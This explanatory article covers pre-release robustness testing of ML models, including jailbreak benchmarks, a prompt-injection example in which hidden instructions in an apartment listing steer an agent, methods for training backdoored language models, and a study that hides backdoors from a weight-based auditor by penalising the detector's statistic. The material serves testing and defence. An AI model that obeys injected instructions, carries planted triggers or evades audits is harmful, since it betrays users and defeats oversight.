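# Testing a trained model's robustness with standard attacks before release

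## What robustness is and how an attack test is run

The robustness of a machine-learning model is how well it keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Developers and auditors mostly measure it by running a set of known attacks against the finished model, counting the failures and comparing the count with that of other models. Researchers developed this method on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They later applied it to language models and to AI agents, which read documents and web pages and act on a user's behalf.

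Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, lists two networks of the same design, WideResNet-28-10, that sort small colour pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The network with ordinary training gets 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures right, and the one trained to resist attack gets 93.69% right. This share is called clean accuracy. If an attacker may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale, a change that people barely see, the first network gets 0.0% right and the second 63.89%. These figures are robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right after the tester has tried every attack in a suite on them. An attack suite is a fixed, published set of attacks and scoring rules that testers run in the same way on every model. The suite used here is AutoAttack,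 which combines four attacks.

The two networks are not perfectly matched, since the hardened one also trained on 10 million synthetic pictures. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) reports a pair whose clean accuracies differ by only a hundredth of a point, partly because the ordinary model is weak. Other ordinary networks of the same design in the paper's table reach 94%. Hardening a model usually lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 96 hardened CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and reports that the hardened models are 7.6 points less accurate on average. The loss can be larger on harder pictures, as the ImageNet figures in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) show.

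| Network and pictures | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Hardened: clean | Hardened: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Grabinski and colleagues) | 89.01% | 0.0% | 89.02% | 57.67% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*) | 76.13% | 0.13% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

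The attacks and the permitted changes differ between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row. A buyer also cannot take a drop in clean accuracy as a sign of resistance. RobustBench also lists a WideResNet-28-10 that its developers proposed as a defence, with a clean accuracy of 91.03% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

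An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known demonstration, in which a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon after the photograph is altered by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

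Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of *n* inputs by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change pushes the total the same way. The total shifts by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with the number of inputs, though no single input moves by more than ε, and even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so a tester learns little from adding noise to pictures and has to search for the damaging change.

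Someone attacking a language model usually wants forbidden behaviour rather than a wrong label. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, stresses in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* that the user supplies the input. In a harmless example, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained three small language models never to write the word "purple". When asked what colour red and blue make, one model replied that the result lies somewhere between the two. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided the word on all 285 ordinary test questions. Kim and colleagues then ran an automated search for a string of text to append to the questions. With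 that string added, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

A prompt injection is an attack on the user of an AI agent. Someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them against the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party outside the conversation and gives the example of a user who asks an agent to research apartments. One listing contains hidden instructions, and the agent recommends that apartment although another would suit the user better.

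### Threat models and access

A robustness figure can be interpreted only if the tester states the threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they may use. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks in a similar way, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the whole network and may move each colour value by up to 8 steps. The score of 63.89% applies only under those conditions and doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who rotates the picture or sticks a patch on it.

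Testers use shorthand for the attacker's knowledge more often than for any other part of the threat model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input change the output. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker gets the model's confidence in each class or only its top answer, and calls partial knowledge of the model grey-box.

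A model's score can differ substantially between white-box and black-box attacks. Grabinski and colleagues tested the same hardened ResNet-50 with both, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures and the same limit on the change. Its accuracy was 42.23% under the white-box attack and 56.58% under a black-box attack that tries random alterations until the label flips.

Even a company that keeps its weights secret has reason to test its model with white-box attacks as well as black-box ones. Kim and colleagues chose white-box access because attacks developed on one model frequently work on others, including closed ones. O'Reilly's *Evaluating Model Robustness to Adversarial Inputs* also warns against counting secrecy as a defence. A developer can always give its own testers the weights, and a white-box result still holds if the weights leak.

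### One test, step by step

The tester freezes the build, states the threat model, and chooses the attacks and the attempt budget. The tester then runs the attacks, has a judge score the outputs, compares the score with that of a reference model, and decides whether to release the build.

Freezing means fixing the exact version that will ship. Chen and Liu point out that developers often adjust a model after training, for instance by compressing it to save memory. A tester who attacks the uncompressed model has then not tested the product. For a language model, the build may also include safeguards, meaning the filters and monitors around the model. The tester has to record whether these were switched on, because a score obtained with them on measures the whole system rather than the model alone.

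The tester next writes down the threat model, which narrows the choice of attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a recent choice for language models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a toolkit that recombines them automatically. In July 2026 it reported running several hundred thousand of the resulting prompts against four leading models, with their safeguards in place, under identical conditions.

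The attempt budget, often written *k*, is how many tries the attacker gets before the tester scores a case as resisted. It should be chosen as carefully as the attacks. In the purple experiment, the search needed 100 steps to break one of the models before its special training and more than 500 afterwards. A tester who stopped at 100 steps would have wrongly reported that the training worked. FAR.AI expresses the budget in money, estimating what an attacker with its toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably.

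Running the attacks mostly means following the same procedure every time. The tester first records how the model performs on ordinary inputs, because a failure that also occurs without an attack doesn't show that the attack worked. In its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons measures a baseline safety score, applies publicly known jailbreaks, and then scores the model again with the same evaluators.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A rule is enough for an image classifier, because the label is either right or wrong, and for the purple experiment, which needs only a search for one word. It is harder to decide whether an answer gives real help with a dangerous task, and two judges may disagree. The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successes under a stated rule. FAR.AI's rule is stricter than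 most. An attack counts as a "universal jailbreak" only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Under a laxer rule, more attacks would have counted as universal jailbreaks, and finding them would have cost less.

The tester then compares the score with others. A robust accuracy of 64% is hard to judge alone, but easier to judge if an ordinary network scores 0% and the leading one scores 74%. MLCommons makes two comparisons. It reports how far each system falls from its own baseline score, which it calls the "Resilience Gap", and it grades systems relative to a reference system. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three systems earned "Very Good", which means somewhat better than the reference, and none earned the top grade. Of 39 models that MLCommons tested, none scored as well under jailbreak as in its ordinary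 safety rating. A developer's most convenient reference is its own previous release, but FAR.AI objects that this comparison shows only whether a model has improved, and an improved model can still be easy to break. Whatever the reference, small differences need error bars before anyone acts on them.

Models differed widely in FAR.AI's tests. The toolkit broke Grok 4.5's safeguards in every field for an estimated $58, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's for less than $300. It produced no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, retrain it or add safeguards, and no attack suite provides a threshold for that decision.

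### Testing and proof

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a 2017 blog post by Goodfellow and Papernot, distinguishes two activities that engineers often combine. Testing means running a system under various conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving strong reasons to believe that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of circumstances, including ones nobody has tried. A tester who finds *n* inputs that make a model fail has shown that at least *n* such inputs exist. Security requires an upper limit on that number, which testing cannot provide because an attacker can send an input the tester never tried. The post concluded that models should be verified, but that at the time people only knew how to test them.

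High accuracy against one standard attack does not prove that a defense is strong. The same post introduced CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and claimed that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", which contradicts the post's own argument. Kim and colleagues supply a counterexample. They trained their purple-avoiding models further on texts containing attack strings, and the models then resisted new strings of the same kind 100% of the time. When they reran the search against the retrained models, resistance fell below 9% in all three.

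Some networks can now be given a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no input within a stated range changes the model's output. For one small network, RobustBench reports that 32.24% of the test pictures are covered by a proof and 32.64% survive AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two numbers. The hardened WideResNet-28-10 has only an attack result, so its true robust accuracy is at most 63.89% and could be much lower. The small network's tighter bounds come with a much lower clean accuracy, 44.73%.

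Chen and Liu reserve the word "verification" for proofs of this kind. Developers releasing models use it more loosely, and when they claim to have verified a model's robustness, they have usually run attacks on it. Readers of such a claim should ask which attacks the developer ran and with what budget.

### Fixed suites and open-ended red teaming

In red teaming, people attack a system as a real adversary would, following up whatever seems to work. This finds failures that nobody had listed beforehand. However, the results depend on who did the attacking and for how long, so they can't be used to compare models that faced different teams.

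AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks. Before it, researchers who proposed a defence commonly chose the attacks for their own evaluation, and some chose weak ones. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced the suite and re-tested dozens of published defences. One with a reported robust accuracy of 66.9% scored 26.93% on the re-test.

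Developers can fit a model to a known list of attacks, deliberately or not. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore invite outsiders to submit results to *RobustBench* from adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for the model under test. The leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack accuracy beside the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. One model has 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would rank it fifth. Attacks transferred from the network it was based on lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, so it ranks sixteenth.

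Skilled people make a similar difference with language models. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who runs the toolkit with little effort, and for some models human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Developers can search in the same open-ended way before anyone else does. OpenAI looks for new prompt injections against its Atlas browser and considers its white-box access to its own models an advantage over outside attackers. Attacks found this way can go into the next edition of a fixed suite. Scores from the two editions are then not comparable, so the tester has to run the reference models again.

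## Why the weights and architecture do not show whether a model is robust

Running an attack suite takes time and money, but a buyer cannot yet replace it by examining the model file. The file describes the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect, and contains the weights, the numbers that fill those layers in arrays of fixed shape. A network hardened against attacks can have the same architecture as an ordinary one. Their weights differ, and researchers have found some signs of robustness in them, but so far no way to measure robustness from the weights alone.

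### What robustness training changes

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output F(x; θ) for an input x gets further from the correct label y:

> minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of L(F(x; θ), y)

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on attacked inputs. The objective becomes a minimum over a maximum:

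> minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(F(x′; θ), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The condition ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε means that no input value changes by more than ε. The inner part describes the attacker looking for the most damaging change allowed, and the outer part describes the developer looking for weights that keep that damage small.

Developers can only approximate the inner maximum, because finding it requires a search. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) used a common method on CIFAR-10. They altered each picture in seven small steps, using a search called projected gradient descent, and then updated the weights on the altered pictures. An altered picture has the same dimensions as the original, and θ has the same number of entries in both formulas. The hardened network therefore has the same layers, array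 shapes and parameter count as it would have had with ordinary training.

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests by changing the examples and rewards used in training. The developer may add examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and train the model to produce the refusals. In reinforcement learning, each answer the model writes receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Neither method needs an extra component for refusing.

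Someone who wants to weaken a model can use the same procedure with different examples. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in training that only a secret trigger sets off. For one kind of backdoor, they paired harmful instructions with refusals, then added versions with a trigger word in the instruction and an answer that complied. They also trained control models without the added versions. A control and its backdoored counterpart have the same architecture and differ only in the values of their weights.

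### Source code and file hashes

A reviewer can find some flaws in ordinary software by reading its code. If a program copies a user's input into memory without checking its length, the reviewer can point to the line, describe the inputs that will cause trouble, and later confirm that the programmer has added the check. A neural network has no line for refusing a request or ignoring a tiny change in a pixel. Its behaviour comes from arithmetic on millions or billions of weights, most of which contribute to many different answers. The code that runs the network does not show whether it is robust, because the same code runs the hardened version and the ordinary one.

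File hashes don't show whether a model is robust either. A hash function turns a file into a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one its developer published, the buyer can be confident of having the developer's file, but a model with a robust accuracy of 0% can pass this check too. Testers can still use a recorded hash to identify which file they attacked.

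### A linear model, where inspection works

For a linear classifier, the buyer can work out robustness exactly from the weights. Such a model computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may move every input value by up to r. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the changes can all push the score towards zero, which shifts it by r times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The label can flip once this shift exceeds the size of the score, so the exact radius within which the label is safe is

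> r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

Two models can give the same input a score of 1.0 but have different radii. The first has a single weight of 1, so ‖w‖₁ is 1 and the radius is 1.0. The second has 100 weights of 0.1, so ‖w‖₁ is 10 and the radius is 0.1. A perturbation one tenth the size can fool the second model, although each of its weights is smaller.

Whether a model is robust still depends on the threat model. If the attacker is limited by the straight-line distance between x and x′ instead of by the change to each value, the denominator of the formula becomes the Euclidean length of w, which is 1 for both models, so they are equally robust against this attacker. Robustness also depends on the input, because an input with a score near zero is easy to flip whatever the weights are. But a buyer with test inputs could compute a linear model's robust accuracy without running an attack, by counting the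 correctly classified inputs whose score is larger in absolute value than ε‖w‖₁.

### Why the formula fails for deep networks

A deep network applies a nonlinear function between its layers, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole network behaves like a linear model and the formula holds. A larger change to the input switches some units on and others off, and each switch changes the network's effective weights. A network with *n* such units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, far too many to check one by one.

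A buyer might still hope that large weights mean a sensitive model. Two tiny networks with one input and two ReLU units show why this fails:

> A(x) = 1 + ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x)
>
> B(x) = 1 − ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x)

Both networks give a score of 1 at x = 0. In A the two units cancel, so the score is 1 everywhere and no attacker can change the label. In B they add up, and the score reaches zero at x = 0.005. The networks have the same layers and the same weights apart from one sign, so any statistic that uses only the sizes of the weights is the same for both. A reader can see the cancellation when there are two units, but a real network has millions that partly cancel, by amounts that differ from one input to the next. Methods that produce certificates have to bound this effect for each input, which takes much more than looking at the weights.

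### What adversarial training leaves in the weights

The weights in a hardened network differ from those in an ordinary one, and the differences follow a pattern. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, collected 71 hardened image classifiers from RobustBench, covering 13 architectures. For comparison, they trained the same architectures without hardening, except on ImageNet, where they used existing ordinary models. They then extracted the convolution filters, which are grids of nine weights that a network slides across an image to detect local patterns. The hardened models alone contained more than 600 million filters.

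Gavrikov and Keuper measured the sparsity, diversity and orthogonality of each layer. Sparsity is the share of filters whose weights are all close to zero, so that they contribute almost nothing. Diversity is how evenly the filters spread over different shapes, and orthogonality is how little groups of filters duplicate one another. Layers in hardened models were less sparse, more diverse and more orthogonal than those in ordinary models. A single basic shape accounted for 67% of the variation between filters in ordinary models and 39% in hardened ones.

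The most visible difference was in the first layer, where almost all the hardened models had many filters that simply add up the colour channels. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that such a filter, followed by a ReLU, works as a threshold that removes small changes before they reach later layers. They compared the first layer's output for clean and attacked pictures and found that the attacker's changes had disappeared from parts of the image.

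The pattern gets weaker on harder tasks. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, the filters of hardened and ordinary models differed by 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 0.01 on ImageNet. Yet the hardened ImageNet models classified 30.8% of attacked pictures correctly on average, while ordinarily trained models typically get about zero. Gavrikov and Keuper think the ImageNet models look alike partly because they are smaller and less robust, and they left out the first layer of those models because its filters are larger. Ordinary ImageNet models had filters of exceptionally high quality by all three measures but were not robust, so Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that filter quality isn't a sufficient test of robustness.

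A statistic of this kind has other problems as a robustness score. It contains no ε and no description of an attacker, so it can't show whether a model resists changes of 8 steps or only 2. Some of the difference between hardened and ordinary models may come from the data, since several hardened models had extra training pictures and their ordinary counterparts had none. If buyers began to rely on the statistic, developers could train for it directly. Gavrikov and Keuper leave open whether that would make a model more robust.

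To test for causes rather than correlations, Siddiqui and Breuel divided ResNet and VGG image classifiers into six blocks, erased some of them, and retrained those with or without attacked pictures while keeping the rest fixed. On CIFAR-10, the finished network was robust only if its early blocks had learned from attacked pictures. When they retrained just the first two blocks of an adversarially trained network in the ordinary way, it lost its robustness, but its accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. The other four blocks still had exactly the same weights from adversarial training, so a buyer who inspected only those would have found what looked like a robust model. On ImageNet the middle blocks mattered too, so an auditor can't rely on checking the same blocks in every model. In every case, Siddiqui and Breuel determined whether a network was robust by attacking it with 200 steps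 of projected gradient descent.

Researchers have also trained programs to predict a network's properties from its weights. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), predictors using simple statistics of the weights ranked image classifiers by clean accuracy almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). The result does not extend easily to larger networks. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) applied simple weight statistics to ResNet-18 networks and concluded that accurate prediction would need more advanced methods. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises most earlier tests for using networks far smaller than those in use, and introduces collections of trained models with up to 86 million parameters.

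The labels in these new collections are clean accuracy, error on corrupted pictures and, for some models, an upper bound on how fast the output can change, but not robust accuracy under attack. Training a predictor of robust accuracy would first require attacking every model in the training collection, and any weakness in those attacks would carry over to the predictor.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

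Several groups have tested whether an auditor can find a planted weakness in a trained model. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, set up the test as a game between two teams. The first team trained pairs of models that performed almost equally well on ordinary inputs, but one model in each pair had an undesired property. The second team received both models and had to identify the one with that property, in some rounds with hints.

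In the first round, the bad model was an image classifier with a backdoor that made it label any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. Its accuracy on clean pictures differed from its twin's by only 0.4% on average. The second round is closest to a buyer's problem, because only one twin had been trained on attacked pictures. In both rounds, the auditors used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel value one step in the direction that increases the loss.

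| Difference between the twins | Auditors' method | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Adding random noise to pictures | 58% |
| Backdoor | Comparing internal representations | 9 of 15 |
| Backdoor | Tracing decisions back to pixels | 11 of 15 |
| Backdoor | Searching for disruptive internal changes | 43% |
| Backdoor | Gradient attack | 82% |
| Backdoor | Gradient attack, looking only at trucks after a hint | 100% |
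| Adversarial training | Gradient attack | 100% |

A guesser would be right 50% of the time on average and would get at least 11 of 15 right about 6% of the time, so only the gradient attack clearly worked. It identified the bad model without revealing the red triangle. In the adversarial-training round, the auditors succeeded by doing on a small scale what an attack suite does.

Balappanawar and colleagues had less success with the internals of language models. One model had learned to recommend treatments for incurable diseases, and the auditors noticed that it contained LoRA layers, small additional matrices that let developers retrain a model with little compute. The layers showed only that someone had retrained the model, and a developer can remove even that clue by merging them into the main weights before release. Another model promoted a brand of detergent. The auditors found nothing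 by decomposing its weight matrices and switching off layers, but the model mentioned the brand when they chatted with it about relevant subjects. Unlike a buyer, the auditors also had a clean twin for comparison and knew that one of the two models was bad.

Hughes and colleagues gave their auditor less help. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison, and does not know whether a backdoor exists. The simplest method tests tokens, the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text, as possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three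 in 17.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because a real auditor could not put the trigger on the list. Ranking first also means little when most candidates produce the bad behaviour, as 97% of the random tokens did on one model. Searches that used the model's gradients to build a trigger from scratch never recovered the planted one and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

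In a blog post about the same project, Hughes and colleagues also describe two methods that examine a model's internals but require running the model. The first compares the strength of the "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) that accompanies refusing. The strength was so similar in backdoored and clean models that the gap "seems unusable as a detector". The second measures how strongly a candidate token disconnects the refusal signal from the weights that produce it, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

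Ordinary tests did detect side effects of the poisoning. Many of the backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak with unrelated tokens, and their scores on a truthfulness benchmark rose or fell by up to about 10 points. Hughes and colleagues warn that their backdoors are crude and that a developer would probably not release a model with such obvious damage.

### Comparing a model with its known base

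An auditor can learn more from the weights when the model is a fine-tune, meaning a further-trained version of a public base model. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves exactly what the further training changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that newly learned behaviours correspond to the directions in which this difference acts most strongly. They check whether the model's activations line up with any of those directions while it runs. In models trained to forget a topic, this detected questions on the topic with up to 95.42% accuracy. For backdoors, the method flags between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false alarms, according to a later summary by Khilar (2026) in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. However, it detects a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, and an auditor working before release doesn't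 have such a prompt.

Khilar's method does not run the suspect model. The auditor needs its weights, the base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base. For each token in the vocabulary, the auditor multiplies the token's internal representation x in the base model by the weight change ΔW and measures the length of the result, σ = ‖ΔW x‖. A large σ suggests that the further training taught the network to react to that token. The raw values are nearly useless alone because they mostly reflect the base model; even those from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. The auditor therefore computes z = (σ − μ)/s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token's σ across pairs of clean fine-tunes. The token with the highest z in any of the scanned layers is the suspected trigger.

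With ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the auditor's top candidate out of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger in all 14 cases. Khilar then tried two ways of hiding the backdoor from the auditor. The first kept the backdoor out of the early layers that the method scans and filled those layers with other changes. The auditor recovered 0 of 16 triggers. The second added the auditor's statistic to the training loss as a penalty. The auditor recovered 0 of 2 triggers at each of four penalty strengths, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same.

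Khilar's method also detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Conversely, the method still ranked one model's trigger as the top candidate after that model's backdoor had stopped working. The filter study has the same limitation, since either the trace or the behaviour can occur without the other.

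All of Khilar's main experiments used models with at most half a billion parameters, and earlier results suggest that larger models are harder to assess from their weights. Khilar cites a weights-only detector whose AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. In a passage that Khilar quotes, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

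*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models whose developers planted harmless triggers during initial training. It argues that a detector that looks for unusual activations will miss such backdoors if they work through the components a model normally uses.

Even a reliable backdoor detector would not show a buyer whether a model is easy to jailbreak. Khilar's method searches for one planted phrase by comparing a suspect model with clean fine-tunes. A model can be easy to jailbreak without a backdoor, and if the clean fine-tunes are equally easy to jailbreak, the comparison will show nothing unusual.

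### Predicting resistance to jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses signs of jailbreaks in a model's activations to recognise jailbreak prompts and suppress their effect while the model runs. The paper tests the suppression on 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts, and notes that attacks which spread their influence over several layers may escape it. Because the method classifies prompts, it could serve as a safeguard, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks a given model would resist.

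In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) use a model's responses, rather than its weights, to predict how easily it can be jailbroken. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and mapped the models so that those with similar responses sit close together. They predict a new model's attack success rate from the models near it on the map. A map made from harmless prompts was about as useful as one made from a typical category of harmful prompts, which suggests that how a model generally answers carries some information about its resistance to attack.

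Helm and colleagues then tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of the models, using 50 prompts per model instead of the full 2,622. They scored the result by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. The map alone scored 0.87. Combining it with the share of the 50 prompts that broke the model raised the score to 0.94, with 84% of the weight on that share. A developer with many configurations could use the method to decide which ones to test in full first. The prediction still depends on attack results, because Helm and colleagues fitted it each time to 50 other models that they had already tested with the full set of prompts.

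## What can and cannot be proved about robustness without attacking the model

Verifiers are programs designed to prove that a network is robust. They calculate from its weights what it can output for every input in a stated range, and they work best on small networks and small ranges. Cryptographers have proved, however, that a dishonest trainer can plant weaknesses that no efficient test will reveal.

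### Checking a network exactly

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For a picture x with correct label y, a verifier studies the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a wrong class j. It looks for the smallest margin an attacker could produce:

> the minimum of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all wrong classes j and all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

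If the minimum margin over all permitted changes to a picture is positive, no permitted change flips the label, and the picture is certified robust. An attack such as projected gradient descent searches for a change that makes the margin negative, but it can miss one.

A verifier is complete if it computes the minimum exactly. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks (cited in De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*), so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network.

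A test set by Edoardo Manino shows why exact verification of ReLU networks is hard. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, their report on a yearly contest between verifiers. Manino starts from logic puzzles in which the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a formula. He turns each puzzle into a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input per variable. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles fast, and nobody knows how to do that.

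### Cheap bounds on a two-unit network

Verifiers can save time by computing a lower bound, a number that the margin certainly does not fall below. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The two small networks from the previous section show how it works:

> A(x) = 1 + ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x)
>
> B(x) = 1 − ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x)

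If an attacker may move x away from 0 by up to 0.01, then 100x lies between −1 and 1, and each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The lowest score these ranges allow for A is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the method cannot certify that the score stays positive, even though A's score is always 1. The bound is loose because it allows the first unit to output 0 while the second outputs 1, although both receive the same x. For a general radius r, the bound is 1 − 100r for A and 1 − 200r for B. The bound for B is exact, since B's score equals 1 − 200r at x = r.

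Better verifiers enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. Write z for 100x and l for 100r, so that z lies between −l and l. Then ReLU(z) is at least z/2 and at most (z + l)/2. Using the lower line for A's first unit and the upper line for its second gives

> A(x) ≥ 1 + z/2 − (z + l)/2 = 1 − l/2 = 1 − 50r

The terms in z cancel because the lines are written in terms of the shared input, and the certified radius doubles. Other slopes for the lower line are also valid but give worse bounds here. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in 2025 and 2026, searches for good slopes automatically.

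A verifier can also split the problem into cases. If x is negative, both of A's units output 0. If x is positive, both output 100x, and these outputs cancel. A's score is 1 in either case, which completes the proof. De Palma calls this strategy branch and bound, and the leading complete verifiers use it. Two cases are enough for A because its units switch on together, but a real network can need far too many to check.

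| Method | Radius certified for A | Radius certified for B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | below 0.01 | below 0.005 |
| Straight lines | below 0.02 | below 0.005 |
| Splitting into cases | unlimited | below 0.005 |
| True safe radius | unlimited | below 0.005 |

All three methods are sound, meaning that they never certify an input that an attacker could flip. An input they fail to certify may still be safe, as network A shows.

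The guarantee also depends on the verifier's code and on rounding. In the main track of the 2025 contest, the organisers counted 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a tool that samples inputs and doesn't claim to prove anything. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not cover borderline inputs on the buyer's hardware. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

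### Network sizes and certified accuracy

In the main track of the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082. Many of the networks were tiny by current standards. Those in one group, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks of up to 138 million parameters among the contest's tasks. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. An image generator on the list has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary. The 138-million-parameter classifier has about 150,000 such inputs, although some of its tasks let only one pixel change. The contest's two image classifiers built as transformers, the architecture behind language models, have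 fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

The usual summary of proven robustness for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than certified accuracy on the same images (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

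De Palma reports the following averages for seven-layer networks, with up to 600 seconds of verification per picture:

| Pictures and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step of 255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
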